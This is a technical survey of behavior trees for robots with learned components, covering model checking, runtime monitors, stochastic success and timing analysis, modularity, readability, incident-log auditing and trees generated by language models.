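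*BT2Automata* (Matheu, Puranic and colleagues, 2025) translates a temporal behavior tree, whose leaves are formulas, into a timed automaton for the model checker Uppaal. In this paper the formulas have time limits, and a timed automaton is a state machine with clocks. The automaton's control structure is small. A tree of sequence and fallback nodes with *N* leaves needs *N* + 2 states, and a parallel node with ten children needs at most 32, although the formulas at the leaves add more states.

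Matheu and colleagues prove that the automaton and the tree are equivalent, but the tree's nodes have memory, so the automaton never rechecks a step in a sequence once that step has succeeded. In their example, a robot drives to A, recharges unless its battery is above 80%, and drives to B. If the battery falls below 80% on the way to B, the robot doesn't recharge. The equivalence therefore doesn't cover trees that must recheck a guard on every tick.

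The same automaton can also produce a controller. If Uppaal finds a run that ends in the Success state, that run is a plan. In the example, the plan for a robot with a full battery goes directly from A to B, while the plan for a robot that starts at 75% goes to the charger first.

Matheu and colleagues also used the tree's score to train a simulated robot arm to pick up a cube and place it, and the trained policy succeeded in all 100 test runs. This doesn't prove that the policy always succeeds, since one that fails 3% of the time would still pass all 100 runs about one time in twenty. The printed formula for grasping requires only that the gripper close, so a gripper that closes without holding the cube satisfies it.

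With any of these methods, the program on the robot may differ from the model the engineer checked. *A formal implementation of Behavior Trees to act in robotics* (2025) reduces this gap by running the Fiacre model itself on the robot instead of an ordinary behavior tree program.

### Leaves that may do anything

A model checker needs a model of each leaf, and a trained policy has no short description. The usual solution is to list what the leaf may do on each tick and let the model checker try every choice. For example, an action leaf might return any status and move the robot one step in any direction. BehaVerify supports such choices directly. According to Serbinowska and Johnson, it models many standard leaves automatically, but the user has to describe custom ones.

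Suppose the battery robot's track is only 3 m long, with the goal at the end, and the tree has the charging flag. The Go to goal leaf is now a neural network, so on each tick the model allows it to drive forward, drive back or stand still, and to use up to half a percentage point of charge. The charger takes over at 20%, and driving back uses at most 15%, so the safety property holds for every series of choices, including those of a badly trained network. An engineer can therefore retrain the leaf without repeating the proof.

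Model checking a tree with a learned leaf works only if the leaf's model includes everything the real leaf can do. In the warehouse task of Rietz and colleagues, the unconstrained robot lost its item in more than half of the episodes. If the model of its Move leaf changed only the robot's position, a model checker would wrongly confirm that the item stays in the gripper. If the model allowed Move to drop the item at any time, the property would fail. The model can omit the drop only if something else prevents it, such as a shield that blocks the release command.

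Liveness does not survive the same treatment. On the 3 m track, F(*p* = 3) is false because the leaf may stand still forever. The model checker needs an assumption to exclude this, for example

G F(Go to goal runs) → F(*p* = 3),

which means that if the leaf gets control again and again, the robot eventually reaches the goal. A weaker assumption, that each run of the leaf ends in success or preemption, is not enough. The leaf could drive back and forth until the battery is low, recharge and start over.

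For a single leaf, the assumption is nearly the same as the conclusion. It is more useful in a large tree, where the engineer makes one such assumption for each leaf and the model checker tests whether the leaves together complete the task or undo each other's work. But training does not establish these assumptions or the time limit that the convergence theorem requires.

The designer also cannot rely on the weaker CTL claim that the robot can always still reach the goal. This claim holds for the model because some series of choices leads there, but the trained network may never make those choices. By contrast, a proof about all runs of the model covers every network that stays within the permitted actions.

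### Putting the network into the model

To prove liveness without such an assumption, the engineer has to include the actual network in the model. Matheu and colleagues criticized BehaVerify for replacing neural leaves with ranges of possible outputs, but in 2025 Serbinowska and colleagues described a version that includes the network. They call trees with neural networks in their leaves neuro-symbolic behavior trees.

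Two practical ways of model checking a tree that contains a neural network were tested on a drone moving on a grid. The network takes the positions of the drone and its target and picks one of four directions or no move. One method computes the network's output inside nuXmv using rounded numbers. Checking that the drone never hits an obstacle took 53 seconds for a network with 100 neurons and 153 seconds for one with 300. The other method runs the network on every possible input beforehand and stores the answers in a table. The check then took about 0.07 seconds for any network size.

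The table grows with the number of inputs. On a larger grid with 6.25 million combinations of drone and target, nuXmv proved the safety property in 29 seconds, but the researchers stopped the liveness check after an hour. Rietz and colleagues' warehouse robot observes 37 numbers, so its table would need 10³⁷ rows even if each number could take only ten values. The current version of BehaVerify can also write the network's layers as formulas, but its published experiments use tables.

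In the 2026 tool paper, Serbinowska and colleagues compared two networks with 1,000 neurons each on a 10 × 10 grid with 22 obstacles. One had learned its training data perfectly, and the other had an accuracy of 99.95%. Neither ever steers the drone into an obstacle:

| Training accuracy | Never in an obstacle | Always reaches a free target |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | proved in 0.87 s | proved in 9.24 s |
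| 99.95% | proved in 0.95 s | counterexample in 33.15 s |

The less accurate network gets the drone stuck by outputting "no move" before the drone has arrived. The drone and target stay where they are, so the network receives the same input on the next tick and repeats the error. In a closed loop, even an error rate of one in 2,000 can therefore leave the drone stuck permanently. High accuracy does not guarantee safety either, since another slightly imperfect network in the 2025 paper flew the drone into an obstacle.

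These proofs apply to one set of weights. If the engineer retrains the network, they have to run the check again, which takes only seconds on a grid this size.

The 2025 paper also applies the table method to a simplified version of ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The full system uses 45 networks, each with six layers of 50 neurons. The tree contains five of them and picks one based on its previous advice, which can be to turn left or right, weakly or strongly, or to do nothing. Serbinowska's doctoral thesis at Vanderbilt University, *On Behavior Trees and their Verification* (2025), also reports on this work.

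The inputs are distances, angles and speeds, which the researchers restricted to whole numbers in a small region. For 16,524 combinations, the model took 2.6 seconds to build and 2.6 seconds to check. For 456,775 combinations, it took 115 seconds to build, and they stopped the check after ten minutes. It was probably slow because each of the five networks needs its own table. Within such regions they proved, for example, that the system always follows a strong left turn with a weak left turn.

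A proof of this kind covers only the listed inputs. The network could in principle give different advice between two whole-number distances, and the model checker would not detect this. The researchers also simulated two aircraft in flight and proved that the aircraft stay at least 200 feet apart. They call this a proof of concept because the model rounds positions heavily and checks the distance only every six seconds, so the aircraft could collide between checks.

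They suggest that neural network verifiers could replace the tables. A verifier would prove a general statement about the network, such as "if an obstacle lies to the left, the network does not steer left", and nuXmv would use that statement in place of the network.

### Monitors that act during a run

A runtime monitor checks a formula while the robot runs. Serbinowska, Tumlin and colleagues (2024) turned to runtime monitors in *Verification of Behavior Trees with Contingency Monitors* after verifying a grid model of a drone that moves at most one square per tick. When they flew the simulated drone faster, it broke this assumption, hit obstacles and got stuck in loops.

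Their program translates an LTL formula into a Büchi automaton, a state machine that accepts or rejects infinite runs. During the flight, the monitor keeps a list of the states the automaton could be in. If the list becomes empty, the run has violated the formula. If the automaton reaches an accepting state that it can never be forced to leave, the formula is certain to hold. Otherwise the verdict is "unknown". The monitor is part of the tree, so the designer can attach a response, the contingency, to each verdict.

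The drone normally moves two squares at a time. If a monitor reports a violation, it moves only one:

- The safety monitor checks whether the planned move would end in an obstacle. Checking the drone's present position would be useless, because by then it would already have crashed.
- The other monitor reports a violation when the drone is about to reverse its direction. It exists because the drone could overshoot a target by one square, fly back two and overshoot it again.

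The second formula replaces the liveness property the researchers want, "the drone eventually reaches its target". A monitor could never report a violation of that property, because the drone might still arrive later, but it can detect a sudden reversal immediately.

The researchers then used nuXmv to verify the tree together with its monitors. The model checker proved that the drone avoids obstacles, and it found a crash when the safety monitor was left out. Liveness was much harder to prove. The proof took about 25 minutes on the easiest grid, a sparse 9 × 9 one, and they did not complete it for any other grid.

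The monitors ran about as fast as those from Copilot, a NASA tool for generating monitors. But Copilot's monitor reported a reversal one step late, after the drone had turned back.

Slowing down works because the drone's hand-written controller always picks a free neighboring square, so a single step is safe. A learned controller might pick a blocked square, and then slowing down would not help. At double speed, the drone could pass through the obstacle, because the safety formula as printed checks only the square where the move ends. With a learned controller, the monitor should check every square along the move, and the response should be to stop or hand over to a trusted controller.

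The reversal monitor also misses loops in which the drone never reverses, such as circling around a block of four squares or standing still, as the drone with the 99.95% network does.

A deadline would catch both. "The drone reaches its target within 40 ticks" is a safety property, because a run has violated it if the drone hasn't reached the target when the 40 ticks are over. BehaVerify can express this property with a variable that counts ticks. The tree can respond to a missed deadline by switching to a hand-built controller, as Sprague and Ögren do with their time budget.

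## How are a tree's success probability and running time calculated?

Model checking can show that a tree might fail, but since this is true of almost any tree with a learned leaf, an engineer also needs to know how often it fails and how long it takes. *Performance Analysis of Stochastic Behavior Trees* (Colledanchise, Marzinotto and Ögren, 2014) shows how to calculate both from measurements of the individual leaves.

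In a stochastic behavior tree, each action leaf has a probability of success, a probability of failure and a mean time for each outcome. The method turns every control flow node into a Markov chain, a set of states with fixed transition probabilities that depend only on the current state. Each state represents which children have succeeded or failed. A fallback node with three children needs seven states: three in which a child is running, three in which one has just succeeded, and one in which all have failed.

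The node's success probability is the chance that its chain ends in a success state. The node then acts as a single leaf in its parent's chain, and the calculation is repeated up to the root. The same method works for parallel nodes, but their chains need many more states because their children can finish in any order.

### Three leaves by hand

Suppose a robot has to pick up a box and place it on a shelf. It has a fast grasp (A), a slower backup grasp (B) and a placing action (C):

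```
Sequence
├── Fallback
│   ├── A: succeeds 80% of the time, takes 10 s
│   └── B: succeeds 50% of the time, takes 20 s
└── C: succeeds 90% of the time, takes 5 s
```

The durations are averages and apply to successes and failures alike. B runs only if A fails, so the fallback node succeeds with probability 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. The whole tree succeeds with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. A always runs, B runs in 20% of cases and C in 90%, so the mean time is

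10 + 0.2 × 20 + 0.9 × 5 = 18.5 seconds.

A run can end in five ways:

| What happens | Probability | Mean time |
|---|---|---|
| A and C succeed | 0.72 | 15 s |
| A fails, B and C succeed | 0.09 | 35 s |
| A succeeds, C fails | 0.08 | 15 s |
| A fails, B succeeds, C fails | 0.01 | 35 s |
| A and B fail | 0.10 | 30 s |

Successful runs take 17.2 seconds on average and failed ones 23.9.

If B came first, the success probability would still be 0.81, but the mean time would rise to 29.5 seconds. When the children are independent, a fallback node is fastest on average if it tries them in decreasing order of success probability divided by mean time. Here the ratio is 0.08 per second for A and 0.025 for B.

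### The check against simulation

Colledanchise and colleagues tested their formulas on a simulated two-armed robot that looks for an object on the floor, then in the drawers, then in a closet. These searches succeed with probabilities 0.3, 0.8 and 0.2. The robot then tries a one-handed grasp, which succeeds with probability 0.1, and a two-handed one, which succeeds with probability 0.5. If the robot starts without knowing where the object is, the formulas give a 0.888 probability of finding it and a 0.55 probability of then grasping it, so the whole task succeeds about 49% of the time. Successful runs take 169 seconds on average and failed runs take 223.

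In about 80,000 simulated runs of the tree, the success and failure rates per second differed from the calculated ones by at most 0.18%. The paper gives this difference as 0.0018%, but its own figures show that 0.0018 is a fraction, not a percentage. The printed inputs also seem to contain two misprints. The results come out right only if the floor search's success and failure rates are swapped and the one-handed grasp's failure rate is 2 per second instead of 20.

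When the robot searched the drawers first, it had about a 30% chance of succeeding within 100 seconds, compared with about 20% when it searched the floor first. Its eventual chance of success was the same in either order.

The simulator drew each leaf's outcome at random from the distributions the formulas assume, so the close match confirms the algebra but does not show whether real leaves follow those distributions. *Behavior-Tree-Based Person Search for Symbiotic Autonomous Mobile Robot Tasks* (2021) uses the same formulas for a mobile robot that searches for people.

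### No interruptions, and a particular kind of clock

The method assumes that a leaf which has returned Success or Failure keeps returning it until its parent finishes, and that conditions do not change during that time. This rules out most preemption. Suppose the battery robot from the beginning is at the charger with 10% charge. Charge and Go to goal both work perfectly if nothing interrupts them, so the formulas give a success probability of 100% and a time of 19 seconds, but the real tree loops at the charger forever. The formulas describe a tree whose nodes have memory. A tree with reactive guards like this robot's needs a model that includes the battery level.

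The times to succeed and to fail also follow exponential distributions. An action with a mean of 10 seconds then has about a 10% chance of ending within the first second, which is implausible for most grasps. The expected remaining time also doesn't depend on how long the action has been running, so an action that has run for a minute still needs another 10 seconds on average. A learned leaf that hovers beside an object for a minute will probably keep hovering, so the model is of little use for choosing a time limit.

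When a subtree becomes a child of a larger node, the method treats its total time as exponentially distributed, like the times of the leaves. Two successful actions in a row, averaging 10 seconds each, then have a 22% chance of finishing within 5 seconds, although the true figure under the leaves' own distributions is 9%. This approximation does not affect the mean times or the eventual success probability.

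### When the backup fails together with the first choice

The formulas give each leaf the same success probability whether its siblings succeeded or failed. Multiplying these probabilities requires this independence, though Colledanchise and colleagues do not list it among their assumptions.

Suppose both grasps were learned from the same demonstrations, which included few shiny boxes. If A fails, the box is probably shiny, and B will probably fail as well. If B succeeds only 10% of the time after A has failed, the fallback node succeeds with probability 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.82, and the tree with probability 0.738 instead of 0.81. Without B, the tree would succeed with probability 0.72, so B adds 1.8 percentage points instead of the 9 calculated from the test scores. The robot still spends 20 seconds on B in about one run in five.

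B's test score of 50% can be accurate and still overstate how often B succeeds in the tree. B might succeed on 60% of the boxes that A can handle and on 10% of the others, which averages 50% if A can handle four fifths of the test boxes. But the tree runs B only on the boxes that A can't handle, where B succeeds 10% of the time. B also has to start wherever A's failed attempt left the box and the arm, and this distribution shift can lower its success rate further.

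If the designer knows only the two separate scores, the tree's success probability could be anywhere from 0.72 to 0.90, even if A's attempt leaves the scene unchanged. It reaches 0.90 if B succeeds on every box where A fails. If B succeeded on only 30% of all boxes but on 80% of those where A fails, it would raise the tree's success probability to 0.864. It therefore makes sense to train B on the boxes where A fails, or to give it a different sensor, and to test it on those boxes as well.

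Retrying a leaf has the same weakness. At least one of two independent tries with A would succeed 96% of the time, but both tries are on the same box, so they may not be independent.

Dependence between leaves can raise or lower a sequence's success probability. If A and C both fail on the same heavy boxes, their failures overlap and the sequence's success rate is higher than the product of theirs. More often, one leaf ends in a state that makes the next more likely to fail. If C succeeds 90% of the time after A's grasp but only 60% after B's looser one, the tree's success probability drops from 0.81 to 0.78. The loss can be far larger, as in the skill chains of Wagh and colleagues.

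### Where a learned leaf's numbers come from

The 2014 method assumes the leaf probabilities are known. For a learned leaf, someone has to measure them, and the tree's final success percentage does not show the limits of that measurement.

Suppose a leaf succeeds in all of 1,000 independent trials. If its true failure rate is *q*, the chance of this is (1 − *q*)¹⁰⁰⁰, which is 5% at *q* = 0.3%. At the 95% confidence level, the trials are therefore consistent with a failure rate of up to about 0.3%. If each leaf in a sequence of ten failed that often, the sequence would fail in about 3% of runs.

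This 3% is the right limit if all ten steps run the same policy, for example a Move controller that makes ten trips. The limit is lower for ten different policies that each had no failures in 1,000 trials. If each had a failure rate of 0.3%, the chance of seeing no failures at all would be about one in ten trillion. If the leaves are independent, the ten records together give a limit of about 0.3% on the failure rate of the whole sequence.

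If the designer runs the complete tree 1,000 times without a failure, they get the same limit without assuming independence. However, any change to the tree requires a new test, whereas measurements of single leaves can be reused as long as their starting states stay the same.

With fewer trials, the uncertainty is much larger. A leaf that succeeds in 40 of 50 trials has a true success rate of roughly 67% to 89%. Backups get the least data, because 50 runs of the tree above give B only about ten trials. If B succeeds once in those ten, its true rate could be from about 2% to 40%. Getting 100 trials of B takes about 500 runs of the tree, or a simulator that can save the states in which A failed and start B from them.

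These ranges hold only for the kinds of starting states tested. Suppose every trial began with the box in the middle of the table, but 5% of real boxes lie near the edge, where the grasp fails half the time. Those boxes alone would cause a failure rate of 2.5%, eight times the limit that 1,000 trials without a failure seemed to establish. Retraining the policy also makes the old figures obsolete. If a learned classifier labels trials as successes or failures, its errors add to the uncertainty.

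### Counting inside the running tree

Testers can avoid part of the independence problem by estimating leaf probabilities from runs of the whole tree. Hannaford (2019), in *Hidden Markov Models derived from Behavior Trees*, divides the number of times each leaf returned Success by the number of times it ran. For B, this counts only the runs in which A had failed, so the estimate approaches the relevant 10% rather than the 50% from a separate test.

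Hannaford puts all the leaves into one Markov chain instead of building a chain for each node. Every leaf is a state, and two more states stand for the success and failure of the whole tree. For the box robot with correlated grasps, the chain is:

| Leaf | After Success | After Failure |
|---|---|---|
| A | C (0.8) | B (0.2) |
| B | C (0.1) | tree fails (0.9) |
| C | tree succeeds (0.9) | tree fails (0.1) |

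The chain still gives C a single success rate, whichever grasp came before it. To correct this, the designer can split C into "C after A" and "C after B", but each then has less data. A loop that repeats a subtree until it succeeds adds a jump back to an earlier leaf in the chain. If two subtrees run under a parallel node, the chain needs a state for every pair of their leaves, which Hannaford thinks may make the method impractical for such trees.

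He is mainly interested in tasks where an observer cannot see which leaf is running, such as a surgical procedure recorded only through noisy sensors. The chain then becomes a hidden Markov model, in which each state produces observations with certain probabilities. Standard algorithms can use the observations to find the most likely order of the leaves and estimate their success rates.

He tested this on 15,000 simulated runs of trees whose models had 6 and 16 states. The algorithm recovered the order of the leaves well in most conditions, and almost perfectly when the leaves produced clearly different observations. It often made the estimates of the success rates worse, starting from guesses with a typical error of about 0.1 and ending with errors of 0.2 to 0.6. A robot that runs its own tree can log every status, so it doesn't need this step.

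Logs can also be used to estimate how a leaf's chance of success depends on the situation. *Planning under Uncertainty from Behaviour Trees* (2025) describes a method that predicts the outcomes of a robot's actions by learning Bayesian networks, which model how the probabilities of several variables depend on one another. The method combines these networks with a state space taken from the tree to form a Markov decision process, then solves it to decide when each action should run. For example, if a blockage is likely late on a route, the robot should take another path from the start. The method shortened completion times in navigation and search tasks.

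## Do modularity and readability survive when parts of the tree are learned?

Combining success rates leaf by leaf makes sense only if an engineer can test, replace and reuse each leaf separately. Behavior trees have a reputation for being modular in this way and easy to read, but most of the evidence for both comes from hand-written trees.

### What the modularity theorem proves

Every subtree has the same interface, receiving a tick and returning one of three statuses. Ögren and Sprague call behavior trees optimally modular within a particular class of control structures, based on a result in *On modularity in reactive control architectures, with an application to formal verification* (Biggar, Zamani and Shames, 2020).

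They redraw each controller as a decision structure, a graph without loops whose points are actions and conditions and whose arrows are labeled with return values. The program chooses an action by starting at the entry point and following the arrow that matches each return value until no arrow matches. In the battery tree, the battery condition has a Success arrow to "Go to goal" and a Failure arrow to "Charge", which has a Success arrow to "Go to goal".

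A module is a group of points that a single point could replace without changing the rest of the graph. All arrows into the group must enter at the same point. If Success at one point leads outside the group, Success at every other point must lead either to the same outside point or to another member, and the same applies to Failure. The battery condition and Charge form a module, because Success in either leads to Go to goal.

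Biggar and colleagues measure a graph by its cyclomatic complexity, a standard measure of software complexity:

*a* + *s* − *n* + 1,

where *a* is the number of arrows, *n* the number of points and *s* the number of points without outgoing arrows. The battery tree scores 3 + 1 − 3 + 1 = 2. With the module drawn as one point, a chain of two points remains, which scores 1. The inside of the module is also a chain and scores 1. The highest score that remains after a program has broken the graph down into its modules is the essential complexity, here 1.

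The theorem is that a decision structure with Success and Failure arrows is equivalent to a behavior tree exactly when its essential complexity is 1, the lowest possible value. Some sensible designs do not meet this condition. Suppose a failed charge should make the robot call for help, a failed drive should make it back up, and neither response should lead to another action. This structure has an essential complexity of 2, and no tree that uses each of its five leaves once makes the same choices for every combination of leaf results.

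The result covers only sequence and fallback nodes without memory. Biggar and colleagues leave state machines to future work, so they do not prove that trees are more modular than state machines.

The theorem still holds when leaves are learned, because it doesn't depend on what is inside them. By a second result, an engineer can replace a subtree without repeating a proof if the new one returns Success and Failure in the same states as the old one and guarantees at least as much about what happens while it runs. A retrained leaf can meet both requirements if the same conditions still determine its status and the proof assumed very little about the old leaf. But only the properties the engineer had proved are sure to carry over, and these rarely include a success rate.

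### Trees and state machines

Sprague and colleagues illustrate the practical benefit with their underwater vehicle. They start with a small tree that checks safety, operator clearance, mission updates and mission completion, in that order. They then replace each part with a detailed subtree without changing the top of the tree. They do not compare the tree with a state machine or measure anything.

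In *Comparison between Behavior Trees and Finite State Machines*, Iovino, Förster and colleagues (2024) built a behavior tree and a state machine for the same mobile robot arm, using the same code for the robot's skills. They counted how many nodes and connections an engineer has to add or remove to make a change. Adding a recharging behavior to a task with one cube took 8 edits in both designs. In a task with five cubes, it took 6 edits in the tree and 26 in the state machine, because each of the machine's 22 action states needed its own transition to the new recharging state.

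The robot behaved much the same under both designs, so the difference is in maintenance. Iovino and colleagues counted edits but did not time engineers making them, and the result depends on their choice of state machine. They also report a cyclomatic complexity of 1 for the small tree and 14 for the small state machine, but the comparison is not fair. The tree's score is its essential complexity, calculated after breaking it into modules, while the state machine's score comes from the plain formula, which would give the tree about 4.

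*Behavior Trees and State Machines in Robotics Applications* (2022) found that people working on open-source robot projects structure behavior trees and state machines, and reuse their code, in similar ways, so their use showed no obvious advantage for trees.

### The same edit can leave the training valid or not

The skills in these experiments were conventional software, except for a neural network that computed the grasping points. Suppose instead that the policies for moving, picking, placing and searching were all learned, and consider two edits that each take six changes to the tree.

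The first adds a docking step at the end. The convergence sets of the earlier leaves stay the same as long as Dock never returns Failure, because the states in which Dock runs used to count as success. The old policies can therefore stay as they are, and only Dock needs training. It must not disturb the delivered cubes.

The other edit adds a recharging guard at the left of the tree. The convergence set of every leaf to its right now also requires a charged battery, and the guard can interrupt any of them. Move may have to resume from the charger with a cube in the gripper, a state it has never started from. The designer has to recheck all the old policies, even though their code hasn't changed.

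Other edits can be analyzed in the same way:

| Edit | Change to the tree | Learned leaves to recheck |
|---|---|---|
| Add a last step | One new subtree | The new leaf |
| Add a guard on the left | One new subtree | Every leaf to its right |
| Retrain one leaf | None | The leaf that starts where it ends |
| Tighten a postcondition | One condition | The leaf that achieves it and the one that follows |

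Pereira and Engel present it as an advantage that their learning node leaves the tree's structure unchanged. This keeps the code modular, but a leaf trained with penalties for violating its active constraint conditions (ACCs) learns behavior specific to its neighboring nodes, so its training is not modular.

Learned constraints could restore part of the modularity. Rietz and colleagues train the network that blocks harmful actions separately from the policy. After an edit to the tree, a designer could train a new blocking network for the new condition and keep the old policy. Their leaves also did well on a combination of tasks they had not been trained on.

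However, adding a mask to trained policies sharply lowered success in the same warehouse, except for leaves that had already learned to respect the conditions the mask enforced. A condition introduced by an edit is also new to the policy, so a similar loss is likely.

The data may be inadequate too, because experience recorded under the old tree may contain few violations of a condition added later. Separate masks can also conflict. An action may pass the masks for both the forklift and the box but lead to a state where no action passes both.

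### How much evidence there is for readability

*Design and Evaluation of an Assisted Programming Interface for Behavior Trees* (2026) lists readability as a strong advantage of behavior trees over neural networks because it lets people edit, analyze and validate a controller. Iovino and colleagues tried to measure readability by counting graphical elements, and found 153 in the large tree and 114 in the state machine. They acknowledge that readability is subjective and hard to quantify.

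They also expect an operator to need more training to follow a tree than a state machine. The arrows out of a state show everything that can happen next, while a tree can jump to any branch on the next tick. But a reader can collapse a subtree into one node, which is difficult to do in a state machine with many transitions.

*Behavior Trees for Robotic Systems* (Ghzouli, Horkoff and colleagues, 2026, preprint under review) reports what people who use behavior trees said about them. One researcher visited a team at a Swedish car manufacturer every week for three months and helped it build a tree for a pick-and-place robot. The team's safety expert said the previous tool, which generated state machines with a planner, was hard to follow, and that this made risk assessments and discussions across teams difficult.

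The team and respondents to a survey of 34 practitioners reported that trees improved communication and made the robot's decisions easier to understand. Their views on whether trees scale to large tasks were inconclusive. The company study had only two regular participants, and the survey's respondents were recruited through LinkedIn and a robotics forum, so the survey probably attracted people who already liked trees.

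These are opinions, and neither they nor the element counts show whether a reader can predict what the robot will do. To test this directly, researchers could show people a tree and a situation, ask which leaf runs next, and repeat this with a state machine for the same task. If the leaves are learned, researchers would also have to ask what the robot does while that leaf runs.

Even the switching rules can mislead a reader. *Behavior Trees in Action* (2020) describes the notation as not fully specified and reports that projects extend it. Ghzouli and colleagues point out that control flow nodes mean different things in different software libraries. The same drawing of the battery robot's tree could therefore produce different behavior, depending on whether the sequence node has memory.

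The survey's respondents did not agree on how much detail a tree should show. One began with very fine nodes, found many of them unnecessary, and settled on nodes at the level of the navigation software's commands. A designer can change the level of detail of hand-written leaves at any time, but splitting a learned leaf into smaller ones requires new training.

### Reading an incident log

Suppose a warehouse robot runs the following tree. "Nobody nearby?" is a learned classifier, and Grasp and Deliver item are learned policies.

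```
Sequence
├── Fallback
│   ├── Nobody nearby?
│   └── Stop
├── Fallback
│   ├── Item in gripper?
│   └── Grasp
└── Deliver item
```

The robot bumps into a person. Its program ticks the tree ten times a second and writes a line whenever something changes:

| Time | Nobody nearby? | Item in gripper? | Leaf in control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.0 s | Success | Success | Deliver item |
| 14.3 s | Failure | not ticked | Stop |
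| 14.5 s | Success | Success | Deliver item |
| 15.1 s | Success | Failure | Grasp |
| 15.6 s | Success | Failure | Grasp; bumper detects contact |

At 12.0 s, both conditions hold, so the tree runs Deliver item. An auditor can confirm that this was the correct leaf but can't tell why the policy drove down this aisle.

At 14.3 s, the classifier's output changed and the tree switched to Stop. Nothing else could have caused the switch, because the tree has no other route to Stop. The tree did not check the gripper condition while Stop was running, so the log has no information about the item for 0.2 seconds.

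At 14.5 s, the classifier returned Success again and the robot drove on. The person may have left, or the classifier may have missed someone who was still there, and only the camera images can show which. The auditor can still work out that a rule requiring ten clear readings before moving again would have kept the robot stopped until 15.4 s.

At 15.1 s, the gripper condition failed, so Grasp took over. The item may have slipped when the robot braked, or the Deliver policy may have released it. We also can't tell from the condition's name what it measures. If it reads the command sent to the gripper, as several of the checks that Song and colleagues examined did, the failure means only that the policy commanded the gripper to open.

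**15.6 s.** Grasp was in control when contact occurred. An auditor who read only this line might have the wrong policy retrained. The guard had been returning Success for more than a second, so the more likely cause is a classifier error from 14.5 s onward.

The log also has to record any memory in the tree. Sprague and colleagues' underwater vehicle keeps its abort flag on after a leak stops. If the log omitted the flag, it would show every fault check passing while the vehicle stayed at the surface for no apparent reason.

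The main advantage for auditors is that each line records the decision itself. Anyone with the tree and the statuses can recompute every switch, whereas an explanation of a neural network's choice is usually a reconstruction that may be wrong. In this incident, the auditor can rule out a fault in the priority order within minutes and knows which component to examine. Over many runs, the trace segmentation used by Krsmanović and Finkbeiner can also show which parts of a task a policy performs well or badly.

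The objection is that the log's unanswered questions all concern learned components. As developers move more of a task into one policy, the log becomes shorter and less informative. In the extreme case, a tree with the single leaf "Do the job" records only that the robot was doing the job. Node names can also create false confidence, since "Nobody nearby?: Success" looks like evidence that nobody was nearby.

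The advantage remains despite the objection, because finding the faulty component is a large part of an investigation. But to explain the fault, the auditor also needs the camera images and each policy's inputs and exact weights, and a developer has to decide before an incident to store these.

### Turning a learned policy into a tree

A developer can also try to make the leaf itself readable by running its network, recording its actions and fitting a decision tree to them. A decision tree reaches an action through a series of yes-or-no questions about the state.

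The tree can explain the network only if it matches the network's behavior. *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (2017) reports results on mountain car, a small control problem in which a weak car must rock its way out of a valley. The extracted tree chose the same action as the network in 81.3% of test cases, compared with 78.6% for a standard tree-fitting method. Even with the better tree, an auditor would mispredict the network's action in almost one case in five.

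*Fidelity-Induced Interpretable Policy Extraction for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains that extraction methods usually optimize the reward that the tree earns, and adds a term for agreement with the original policy. A tree that earns the same reward as the network can still mislead an auditor investigating the network. For example, the network might drive close to people while the tree keeps its distance.

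Fidelity matters less if the tree replaces the network on the robot, because the tree then controls the robot. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024) report in *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* that their compact tree programs matched the original agents on a range of tasks and that they could edit the programs to correct misaligned behavior in Atari games. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) simplifies such trees step by step and measures how each cut affects performance.

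These are decision trees and not behavior trees. The conversion looks easy, since "if *p*, do A, otherwise B" becomes a fallback node over B and a sequence of *p* and A:

```
Fallback
├── Sequence
│   ├── p
│   └── A
└── B
```

The two match only if A never returns Failure, because a failed A would hand control to B. The result would also lack much of what makes a designed behavior tree useful. Its conditions would be thresholds on raw numbers such as speed and position, and its actions would have no postconditions that another subtree could build on.

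### Trees written by language models

A language model can write the tree while people or training supply the leaves. For *BTGenBot-2*, Izzo, Bardaro and Matteucci (2026) trained a small model with one billion parameters to turn a written task and a list of robot actions into a tree. It succeeded on 47 of 52 simulated navigation and handling tasks (90.38%) with no example in the prompt, and on 51 (98.07%) with one.

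Other measures are less direct. *Learning Structured Robot Policies from Vision-Language Models via Synthetic Neuro-Symbolic Supervision* (2026) reports task success as judged by hand, and only for trees with a valid format. Readers also need the share of valid trees to interpret such a success rate. For example, if 80% of trees are valid and 90% of those succeed, the robot completes 72% of its tasks.

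*CommandSwarm* (2026) tests eleven open models on writing behavior trees for robot swarms. Two of its measures score how much a tree's text overlaps with that of a reference tree, which is a poor guide to what the tree does because trees with different text can behave identically. For example, Biggar and colleagues point out that a sequence of A, B and C always behaves the same whether A and B or B and C are grouped into a subsequence.

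The opposite error is more dangerous. Suppose a model reverses the root's two children in the battery tree. The overlap is still high because all the nodes are there, but the robot now drives to the goal before checking its battery. A person who knows the tick order can spot this mistake in a five-node tree, and a model checker can find it even in a tree of five hundred nodes.
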